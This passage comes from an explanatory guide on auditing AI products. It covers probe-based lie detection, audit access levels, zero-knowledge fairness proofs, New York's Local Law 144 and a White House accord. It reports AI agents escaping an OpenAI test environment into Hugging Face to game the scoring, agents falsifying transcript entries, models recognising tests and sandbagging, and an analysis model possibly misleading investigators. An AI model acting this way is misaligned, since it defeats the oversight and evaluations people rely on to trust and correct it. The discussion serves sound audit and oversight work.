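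In all these results, the probe was tested on the kind of lie it was trained on. On new kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse. The probes may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive, which wouldn't help with a model that lies for other reasons. A vendor that advertises a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 should say which kinds of lies it tested the detector on.

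Two of the three tasks in the study used only tiny classifiers and invented data, and the third used open-weight models much less capable than today's best. The study's charts of how one resource can replace another show the best of the 64 runs, so a typical attempt would do worse. But an auditor with a better method might learn more from the same access. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team with only black-box access missed.

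I think this evidence supports a narrower version of Casper and colleagues' argument. Black-box access is not enough to find out what is hidden in a model or whether the vendor's evidence is genuine. But an auditor who is comparing how a product treats two groups, and has to choose between more cases and the model's weights, should ask for more cases first.

### Secrets, personal data and changing models

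Companies have some reason to fear for their trade secrets. Even with only black-box access, outsiders have extracted training data from models and used a model's answers to train cheaper copies. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors under a confidentiality agreement may pose less risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit. They also quote Google, which told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than source code access for verifying performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Goyal and colleagues' fairness results partly support Google's claim, but their results on altered responses suggest that "always" is too strong.

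*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that privacy law also limits who can see some datasets, and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from certain technical information. Privacy is a particular problem for fairness audits, because an auditor who compares error rates needs to know each person's group and what the right decision would have been. A buyer that can't share such records can run the auditor's test on its own computers and share only the resulting counts, but the auditor then has to trust the buyer's records.

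A vendor's terms of use may forbid what a safety auditor has to do, such as sending hundreds of harmful requests. The auditor could lose the account halfway through the test or face a legal threat afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safe harbours, which would protect people who test in good faith and follow established practices. Without a safe harbour, an auditor needs the vendor's written permission, and the vendor then knows a test is coming.

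Vendors also change products without telling customers, for example by sending some questions to a cheaper model at busy times. An auditor can check for this by sending the same 500 questions every week. If the share of good answers fell from 90% to 84%, the z-test from the hiring example would give 2.8, which is strong evidence of a real change. A fall to 88% would give only 1.0, so the test can miss small changes. Comparing the answers question by question would catch more of them.

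### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently when it detects a test. Joe Needham and others reported in 2025 that models can often detect tests, and Goyal and colleagues mention this as a growing problem for audits. Test questions tend to be tidier than real ones, and test scenarios more contrived.

If a model fails on 5% of real requests, but recognises 60% of test requests as tests and behaves perfectly on those, the measured failure rate will be 2%. Running ten times as many tests will reduce the margin of error but will not correct the result. A model might also deliberately perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

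Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by using real requests, with names and other personal details removed. If the vendor or buyer keeps logs, they can also compare the test results with what the product did in ordinary use. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using access to the model's internals to investigate sandbagging, but the lie-detection results are a reason for caution, because a probe that recognises one kind of concealment may miss another.

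Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, agents (copies of the models working on their own) broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had recognised the test and read about how it worked, and much of what they did was an attempt to fool its scoring system.

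### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the resulting report, is unusually open about the limits of their access. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

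The investigation covered seven agreed questions, including one added by OpenAI, on topics such as the agents' reasoning and whether they had worked together. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI had responded. These include the questions a customer would most want answered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible.

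OpenAI's own technical report covered much more, including agents' unexpected communication in May, their activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for improvement. The outside investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also contrasts the company's full account with the narrow part it let the investigators examine. A reader who knows only that there was "an independent investigation" could easily assume it covered everything that happened.

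The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for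 well over 95% of the relevant activity. Any auditor can run this check on a vendor's records if a second set of records covers the same events. The check is not a complete safeguard, since OpenAI supplied both sets.

The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it and pick out a few passages for them to read. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They took some time to notice its mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial.

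OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. It also admits, more frankly than most auditors, that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and I have no reason to doubt them.

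Even with these restrictions, the investigation added information that black-box testing could not have provided. From the agents' reasoning and messages, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked, whereas The Decoder had described the attack's goal as stealing the test's solutions.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build the most capable models, so that readers can tell a brief look from a thorough audit. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very rough.

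| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access; internal safety documents; staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; systems the company didn't disclose |
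| 3, high | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4, very high | Full access, with checks on the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether they get the same results, and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. Levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, but only levels 3 and 4 are designed to catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all companies near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 it described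 level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible.

The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit any of these levels well. It was shorter than a level 1 audit, and the investigators relied on OpenAI's word for several important facts, but they had material that a level 1 auditor would probably never see. This suggests that a report should describe the auditors' access in detail as well as name its level.

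An audit can also be right about the system it examined and still mislead a buyer whose system is different. Large AI companies run many versions of their models, including ones adapted for particular customers, and may show auditors only the best-known product. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently when a buyer connects it to email and a payment system. A buyer with an adapted or connected version should therefore ask whether the audit covered that version.

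Few buyers of a CV-screening tool could justify spending $300,000 on an audit, and they don't need to, because the levels are for companies whose models might help people build weapons. But smaller audits could adopt the proposal's way of wording conclusions. Its example for level 1 begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", so the reader knows how long the auditors looked and what they could see. Under the proposal, auditors would also draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. A buyer can do the same when a vendor won't explain a figure.

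### On-site access and secure hardware

Companies can let auditors test a system without revealing its secrets in several ways. The simplest is to have the auditors work on site. They sign a confidentiality agreement, run their tests on computers that the company monitors, and take away only the agreed findings. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

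Such a visit mainly takes people's time, on both sides, plus computing. It lets auditors verify how the system on site behaved and what the records there contained, but not that customers get the same system or that the company produced every relevant record. If the company can watch the tests, it may also learn to pass them next time, so *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the auditors' work.

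Casper and colleagues also describe a remote version. The auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, to which they have full access. The company then runs the tests on the real model without handing over the weights. This saves travel, but the auditors have to trust that the company ran the tests as submitted.

Secure hardware can reduce that need for trust. Some chips have a secure enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into. The company loads its encrypted model into the enclave. The chip then computes a digital fingerprint of the software and the model, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation. The auditor loads the encrypted test questions only if the fingerprint matches the one both sides agreed on. The enclave then releases the results, but not the model or the questions.

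The attestation proves that a particular model, running particular software, produced the results. It doesn't show that the questions were good, and it doesn't show that customers get the same model unless the servers they use provide attestations too. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, which is why level 4 audits would include taking sample chips apart. The cost for a large commercial model is still unclear. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried the approach with Nvidia's H100 chips and software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the trials involved only small systems not in commercial use.

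### Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

A vendor can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a claim about a model without revealing its weights. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, but if the vendor later swaps in a different model, the string will no longer match.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to check decisions about real customers. The vendor commits to a model and proves that it is fair on a set of data the vendor holds. Customers then send in their cases and receive decisions, while the auditor receives commitments to those cases so that the vendor can't change them afterwards. The auditor then picks a random sample of the decisions, and the vendor proves that the committed model made them and that the gap between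 two groups' approval rates is below an agreed limit, such as 5 percentage points. The auditor never sees the model or the customers' data.

OATH tests the model that customers use on the cases they send, which addresses two weaknesses of simpler schemes. A model proven fair on its training data may still be unfair to the people who apply, and a vendor could prove that one model passed an audit and then use another.

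The extra work takes about 0.23 seconds per decision, which customers hardly notice. An earlier scheme, which proved a different kind of fairness, took about four minutes per decision for a network with only 130 parameters. The audit is still slow for larger models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 115 days for a model with 42.5 million parameters, even though OATH needs to check only 7,600 of a million decisions. Proving every decision would take 6,227 days, or about 17 years.

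Zhang and colleagues found a much faster method that needs no individual decisions at all. The vendor commits to its model and takes public statistics about the population, such as census data. From the weights and these statistics it calculates a fairness score, an upper limit on the gap between the groups, and then proves that it did the calculation correctly. For logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, the score is

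$$\text{score} = 0.25\,\Bigl|\sum_i w_i \delta_i\Bigr| + 0.5 \sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature, and $\Delta_i$ is the largest distance between anyone's value and their own group's average.

The proof took 343 seconds for a neural network with 47 million parameters, on one core of a MacBook Air. But the score is so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. For example, a model might have two features with weights of 2 and −1, group differences of 0.1 and 0.2, and a furthest distance of 1 for both. The first term is zero because the weighted differences cancel out. The second is 0.5 × (2 + 1), so the score is 1.5. The vendor has then proved only that the gap is at most 150 percentage points, which is true of every model because no gap can exceed 100.

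The scores for neural networks were looser still. On a standard income dataset, one network had a real gap of 13.8 percentage points, but its score of 98 would mean a gap of 9,800 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the score to compare models of the same design, since fairer models had lower scores in their tests. Even that comparison is rough, because two other networks on the same data had gaps of 9.5 and 0.7 points but scores that differed by only 4%.

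A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly, but a buyer still has to check whether it was the right one. For example, census data used in a test may not represent the people who apply to a particular lender. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a property proved on test data the vendor already knew may not hold on new data, and recommends fresh data independent of the model and its training. OATH avoids much of this problem by using real customers, but it needs each customer's demographic group, which is often unavailable. Most of pymetrics's applicants, for instance, had not stated their race.

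Equal approval rates may also be the wrong measure. A lender could prove that it approves two groups at the same rate even if it approves the most reliable 40% of one group and a random 40% of the other.

For most fairness claims, letting an auditor query the system takes fewer resources than producing cryptographic proofs, and Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that little would be lost. Proofs are more useful for showing a rejected applicant that the model behind the decision is the one that passed the audit, which testing can't do. This is practical for a small lending model, but Zhang and colleagues report that proving a single inference from a language model with 13 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes on powerful chips. That is far too long for a customer waiting for a chatbot to reply.

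## Who pays the auditor and who checks the audit

A vendor can give an auditor full access to its model, records and offices and still influence the result by picking the auditor, deciding which question the auditor answers, or controlling what the auditor publishes. For example, a vendor worried about how its filter treats one dialect can commission an audit of overall accuracy. The report may be correct without showing how the filter treats speakers of that dialect.

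Fees create a less visible pressure. Suppose an auditor charges a vendor $300,000 a year, and the vendor has a 90% chance of renewing the contract after a favourable report but a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report then costs the auditor an average of $120,000 in next year's fees. Many auditors would write it anyway, but vendors will tend to keep those who write favourable reports, so lenient auditors can gain market share even if no auditor changes a finding for money.

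Unpaid auditors still face pressure to stay on good terms with companies. METR's investigators examined the Hugging Face breach without pay, yet the risk of discouraging future invitations affected some of their drafting. Academics who need a company's data for their next paper face similar pressure.

### Two examinations of pymetrics

The hiring-software vendor pymetrics funded a study in which external researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. Under a very different arrangement, Bommasani and colleagues later analysed four years of the company's recommendations and found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one position in ten.

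Both findings can be true, because a model that meets a fairness constraint on one set of people can break it on another. Suppose a model recommends 70% of applicants who play the company's games boldly and 30% of those who play cautiously. In the training data, 50% of group A and 45% of group B play boldly, so the model recommends 50% of A and 48% of B, an impact ratio of 0.96. But at one employer, 70% of applicants from group A and 30% of those from group B play boldly, so the model recommends 58% of A and 42% of B, and the ratio falls to 0.72.

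Inspecting the training process can't reveal this. Bommasani and colleagues class the funded study as a static audit, which cannot show what happens when employers use the system. Even if its researchers had checked real outcomes, seven models would have been too few to show how common the problem was. If about 10.6% of positions show adverse impact on Black applicants, there is a 46% chance that seven positions picked at random would show none.

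But four million recommendations can't show whether the vendor tried to prevent the disparities. That matters to people who judge bias by a developer's diligence, including some of those Ferguson had in mind in the IntelliVision case. To find out, someone has to examine how the company trains its models, which only the company can allow.

Much of the defence of the funded study is that inspecting a vendor's training process takes skilled people and the vendor's cooperation, and an employer that buys one model has little reason to pay for it. The funding also doesn't make the finding false. Bommasani and colleagues could have disputed it, but they cite it as support for the company's statement that it tries to remove bias from each model. The result becomes misleading if a salesperson shortens it to "independent researchers found no adverse impact", which omits both the number of models and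 the words "during training".

The agreement behind the 2026 study barred pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing the research. The researchers kept full control over the design, analysis and interpretation, but they had to sign non-disclosure agreements covering the company's proprietary information.

The vendor still had some influence through its advice. The researchers discussed data cleaning, such as removing duplicates and test models, with pymetrics's data scientists, and report that these choices had minimal effects. They also followed the company's recommendation to treat a score of 0.5 as the line between "recommend" and "do not recommend". This allows a fair comparison with pymetrics's published results, which use the same line, but some clients sort applicants into three or five tiers instead.

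Splitting the scale only at 0.5 could hide a disparity higher up. Suppose a model recommends 580 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 525 of 1,000 from another, a ratio of 0.91. If it "highly recommends" 200 and 120 of them, the ratio in the top tier is 0.60. An employer that interviews only the top tier would have a serious disparity that a test at 0.5 would miss. Bommasani and colleagues defend the simpler split by saying they were mainly studying rejections, which is reasonable, since the finer tiers don't change who gets rejected.

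Pymetrics could also have refused to share its data. It deserves credit for agreeing to terms that left it no control over the outcome. Vendors that expect worse results are presumably less likely to sign, so published studies of this kind may make the industry look better than it is. The agreement gave access only until 31 December 2025, six months before the researchers presented the paper. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis on the same records needs new permission from the company.

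### New York City's Local Law 144

A law can require audits of vendors and employers that would not volunteer for them. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of its results. The law applies to private employers and city agencies that use automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. Each year, they must hire an independent auditor to compare the tool's results by race, by sex and by the two combined, and they must publish the report on their websites. They must also tell applicants that they use such a tool.

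Under this law, an independent auditor is an expert with no financial stake in the company or in the outcome of the audit. This seems to rule out shareholders and anyone whose fee depends on the result, but it allows an auditor whom the employer chose, pays and may hire again next year.

The duty falls on employers because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. Yet most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data or to how the product works internally. An auditor can still calculate impact ratios from outcomes, but will struggle to explain why a ratio is low.

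Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each, the tool is covered. If the employer then drops one interview and weights the score and the remaining interview equally, the tool appears to fall outside the law, even though its weight has grown to 50%, unless the employer uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

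For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

We can't tell from these counts how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report on an obscure page, or have completed an audit and kept it private. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can confirm compliance but not noncompliance. If 10% of the 391 employers had tools that the law covered, the 18 reports would put compliance at nearly half. If 60% did, the figure would be about 8%.

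Employers had good reasons not to publish their results. The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying the maximum would expect to lose about $5,500. Publishing a low impact ratio could invite a federal investigation or a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more. The law doesn't forbid a low ratio, but it may count as evidence of discrimination under other laws, and no federal body had offered protection to employers that published one.

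This may explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose honest auditors complete audits for 100 employers, and 70 of the employers have ratios above 0.8. If half of those 70 publish their reports but only one of the other 30 does, 97% of the 36 published reports will show ratios above 0.8, compared with 70% of all the audits.

The city also appears to tolerate pooled data. An auditor could have complied with the law by publishing pymetrics's pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, without finding any of the 82 positions that showed adverse impact.

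The law relies on complaints for enforcement. It gives the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to look for violations, and applicants no right to sue. *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints as of its publication. That isn't surprising, since an applicant who gets a rejection email rarely knows whether software produced it, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

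In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17.

If the higher count is right, the department caught at most about 6% of the problems at these companies. Some of the 17 may not be violations, because the Comptroller's auditors face the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The department's review found a problem at about 3% of the companies. If each of the 17 problems belonged to a different company, the true share was more than half.

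The discrepancy emerged only because a body outside the city government repeated the work. Nobody routinely repeats the work of the auditors whom employers hire. The law doesn't create a central collection of their reports, so a researcher who wants to compare auditors has to find the reports one website at a time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Trump called the two-page document "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

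The accord describes four layers of protection. Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and to stop them from, for example, hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The remaining layer is an outside audit, for which the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

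A control can operate as intended and still be inadequate. Suppose a company requires staff to review, within 30 days, every conversation its software flags as dangerous. If staff met the deadline every time, an auditor can report that the control operates as intended, even if the software flags only one dangerous conversation in ten and 30 days is far too late. The accord doesn't clearly ask the auditor to assess whether the controls are good enough.

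*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

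The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards. This could help if the auditors point out gaps early. But an auditor who helps write a standard in January and then tests the company against it in March is partly judging its own work. Local Law 144 is a useful comparison because it settles some points the accord leaves open.

| | Local Law 144 | White House accord |
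|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | The employer using the tool | The company building the model |
| What "independent" means | No financial stake in the company or the outcome | Not defined |
| What the auditor checks | Selection rates by race and sex | Whether the company's own controls work as intended |
| Required result | None | None |
| Who receives the report | The public | A committee of the company's board |
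| Penalty | $500–$1,500 per violation per day | None |

The accord covers far more serious dangers than a biased hiring tool, but its rules for auditors are weaker. Its audits could still go much deeper. A New York auditor may see only a spreadsheet of outcomes, while an auditor hired under the accord could get access to internal tests, records and staff, if the company agrees. The board committee can also order repairs, which a member of the public reading a report on a website cannot do.

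The document says that the four layers will give customers confidence, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But none of the layers requires a company to show customers what the auditor found, so they may learn only that an audit took place.

Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse the models. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, points out that he left out the FTC, the agency that pursued Workado and IntelliVision. A company that advertised an independent audit it never had would presumably still risk a consumer protection case, as with any other false claim, but not if it had a shallow audit and described it accurately.

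Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "is a start", and its text says that its steps may later become law. If they do, the definition of independence will matter much more, because companies will have a legal reason to look for the most lenient auditor who qualifies.

### Who should count as an auditor

Two firms that might do this work have complained that the accord doesn't define what it requires of auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) writes that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. The other complaint, Federal News Network's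 *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), is linked to Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN. It adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less.

Both firms stand to gain from the rules they want. Strict qualifications would keep out cheaper rivals and let established firms charge more. They might also exclude university researchers and small non-profits, which produced much of the evidence on sepsis models, hiring tools and chatbots. But the text of the accord supports the firms' central complaint, since it uses the word "independent" without explaining it. Their point about undercutting is also plausible. If one auditor offers a three-month audit for $400,000, another offers a two-week audit for $60,000, and either report would satisfy the promise, a company that wants only to keep the promise will choose the two-week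 audit.

Desai's remedies are fairly modest. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She also observes that the work needs two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Skill in one job doesn't automatically qualify someone for the other. For example, an accountant might confirm that every safety test has a signed record without noticing that the tests are too easy, and a skilled hacker who breaks the model might not ask whether the company kept records of earlier failures.

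Accreditation is the usual way to check auditors in other industries. A separate body examines an audit firm's competence and impartiality, and can withdraw its approval. This would help a buyer who can't judge an auditor, but it certifies the firm, not each report, so an accredited firm can still agree to an audit that leaves out the main risk. Accreditation also works best where experts agree on how to test, but the sepsis studies showed that competent testers can get quite different figures from the same scores.

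Desai describes an existing joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. If a vendor changes its product on a random day, customers will wait an average of about six weeks for the next test. That is much shorter than the year Local Law 144 allows, but still slow for products that change weekly. Desai also warns that smaller developers won't be able to take part if assurance becomes too expensive.

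None of these measures changes who pays the auditor. The best evidence on the effect of changing that comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment there. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat a sample of the measurements. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that emissions were within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

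The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements made the difference. Emissions are also easier to measure than fairness, and Gujarat had a legal limit to compare them with. Still, AI vendors could also pay a fixed fee into a central pool, and a body they don't control could choose the auditor. Vendors could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

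Repeat measurements may be the easiest part to copy. Suppose an auditor has graded 1,000 chatbot replies, and a second auditor regrades 50 of them at random without seeing the original grades. If 10% of the first auditor's grades are wrong, the second has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error, for about a twentieth of the grading work. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is 64%. Someone would still have to decide which auditor was right about each disputed reply, but the check gives the first auditor a reason to be careful.

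Legal protection for audited companies is harder to get right. Employers in New York might publish more bad results if doing so didn't expose them to lawsuits. But a company might also buy a narrow audit mainly for the protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology fears that outside assessments could protect companies more than people, and that fear applies most strongly here. Lawmakers could protect only the act of publishing. An employer that posted a ratio of 0.75 would then face no penalty for posting it, but a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination using evidence gathered in the ordinary way.

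## What to ask the vendor and write into the contract

A buyer can decide what to ask before signing and what the contract requires the vendor to do afterwards, even though buyers have no say in who accredits auditors or how the White House accord defines independence.

Before contacting any vendor, the buyer should write down what task the system will do, whom it could harm and which decisions will stay with people. TAIRC recommends doing this first because a vendor can otherwise demonstrate speed and fluency without showing that the product improves the buyer's work.

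The questions in the table follow the order in which a vendor produces a figure. The buyer should ask for written answers, which it can later attach to the contract.

| Question | A good answer contains | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you measure, and how did you calculate the figure? | A definition of failure with examples, and both numbers in the fraction | "We follow industry best practice" |
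| Which cases did you test? | Their number, source, language and date, and how many were difficult | "Thousands of real-world scenarios" |
| Who or what graded the results? | The grader's version and instructions, and its error rates on this product | "Our AI evaluator is highly accurate" |
| Which cases did you leave out? | The reason for each exclusion, and the number of failures among the excluded cases | "Only invalid data" |
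| Which filters were on, and will they run on our account? | A list for each route into the product, with results for filters on and off | "Multiple layers of protection" |
| What was the threshold, and who can change it? | The setting, both error rates there and at a stricter and a looser setting, and who has permission to change it | "We optimise it for each customer" |
| What were the results for each group? | Cases and errors per group, and a confidence interval for the gap | "No statistically significant differences" |
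| Who ran the test, and who paid for it? | Names, commercial ties and a list of every run | "Independently validated" |

Evasive answers are hard to challenge because they are often true. "We haven't tested that" is a more useful answer, because the buyer then knows what its own test has to cover. A document about something else can also be mistaken for an answer. TAIRC gives the example of a security authorisation, which doesn't show that a model is accurate or fair.

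If a vendor will answer only two questions, I would ask about the filters and who can change the threshold. A buyer can test the system with its own cases and grader, but those tests can't show what the vendor might switch off later.

### "99.5% safe responses, no demographic bias"

Suppose a landlord with 8,000 homes wants an assistant on its website to answer tenants' questions about rent and repairs. A vendor offers one with "99.5% safe responses, no demographic bias". When the landlord asks for evidence, the vendor replies that an advanced AI grader checked 2,000 responses and found 99.5% safe, and that a bias test showed no significant difference between groups. The vendor has not defined "safe" or given any numbers from the bias test.

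The landlord sends the eight questions and learns that the vendor counts a response as "safe" if it contains no abuse, no sexual content and no encouragement of violence or self-harm. Under this definition, if a tenant reports a smell of gas and the assistant offers a repair appointment next Tuesday, the response counts as safe.

The vendor's staff wrote 2,400 prompts in English. Half were ordinary questions and half were meant to provoke a harmful response. The assistant timed out on 240 prompts, and the grader marked another 160 responses "uncertain". The vendor dropped both sets, which left 2,000 responses with 10 failures. At the landlord's request, two people read the 160 uncertain responses and found 30 more failures.

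| | Responses | Failures | Safe by the vendor's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | 2,000 | 10 | 99.5% |
| With the uncertain responses | 2,160 | 40 | 98.1% |
| Ordinary questions only | 1,080 | 4 | 99.6% |
| Provocations only | 1,080 | 36 | 96.7% |

On ordinary questions, the assistant did slightly better than advertised. The time-outs aren't unsafe by the vendor's definition, but one prompt in ten got no response, and the landlord would want to know that in advance. The vendor's staff had also read 300 of the responses the grader passed and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 1,990 passed responses could still be failures, so the true number of failures may be closer to 60 than 40.

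The output filter was on during the test. It covers the website but not the text-message service that the landlord hoped to add. The vendor's engineers can change the filter's threshold for all customers at once, and have never told customers when they did.

For the bias test, the vendor had sent 200 requests for more time to pay the rent, 100 signed with names common among White people and 100 with names common among Black people. The assistant offered a payment plan to 62 of the first group and 55 of the second. The gap of 7 percentage points is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points in favour of the Black names to 21 points against them. The test doesn't support the claim of "no demographic bias" because it can't rule out a gap of 21 points.

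Prompts cost almost nothing to send, so the vendor agrees to a better test. It sends each of 1,000 requests twice, changing only the name. In 48 cases only the White name gets the offer, and in 41 only the Black name does. The gap is now 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 points in favour of the Black names to 2.5 points against them. This is good evidence that names make little difference to these offers, but the vendor still hasn't tested requests from tenants who write in a dialect or a second language.

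The evidence now supports a claim like this:

> In tests by our own staff, on English prompts with the website's filter on, 99.6% of responses to ordinary questions and 96.7% of responses to provocations contained no abuse, sexual content or encouragement of violence or self-harm. One prompt in ten timed out. Changing the name on a request for more time to pay changed the rate of offers by 0.7 percentage points (95% interval: −1.1 to 2.5). We have not tested whether advice about repairs and emergencies is correct, or how the assistant treats people who write in other dialects or languages.

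This version is less appealing as marketing, but the exchange still reflects fairly well on the vendor. The landlord has also learned that nobody has checked how the assistant handles gas leaks.

### An acceptance test on the buyer's own cases

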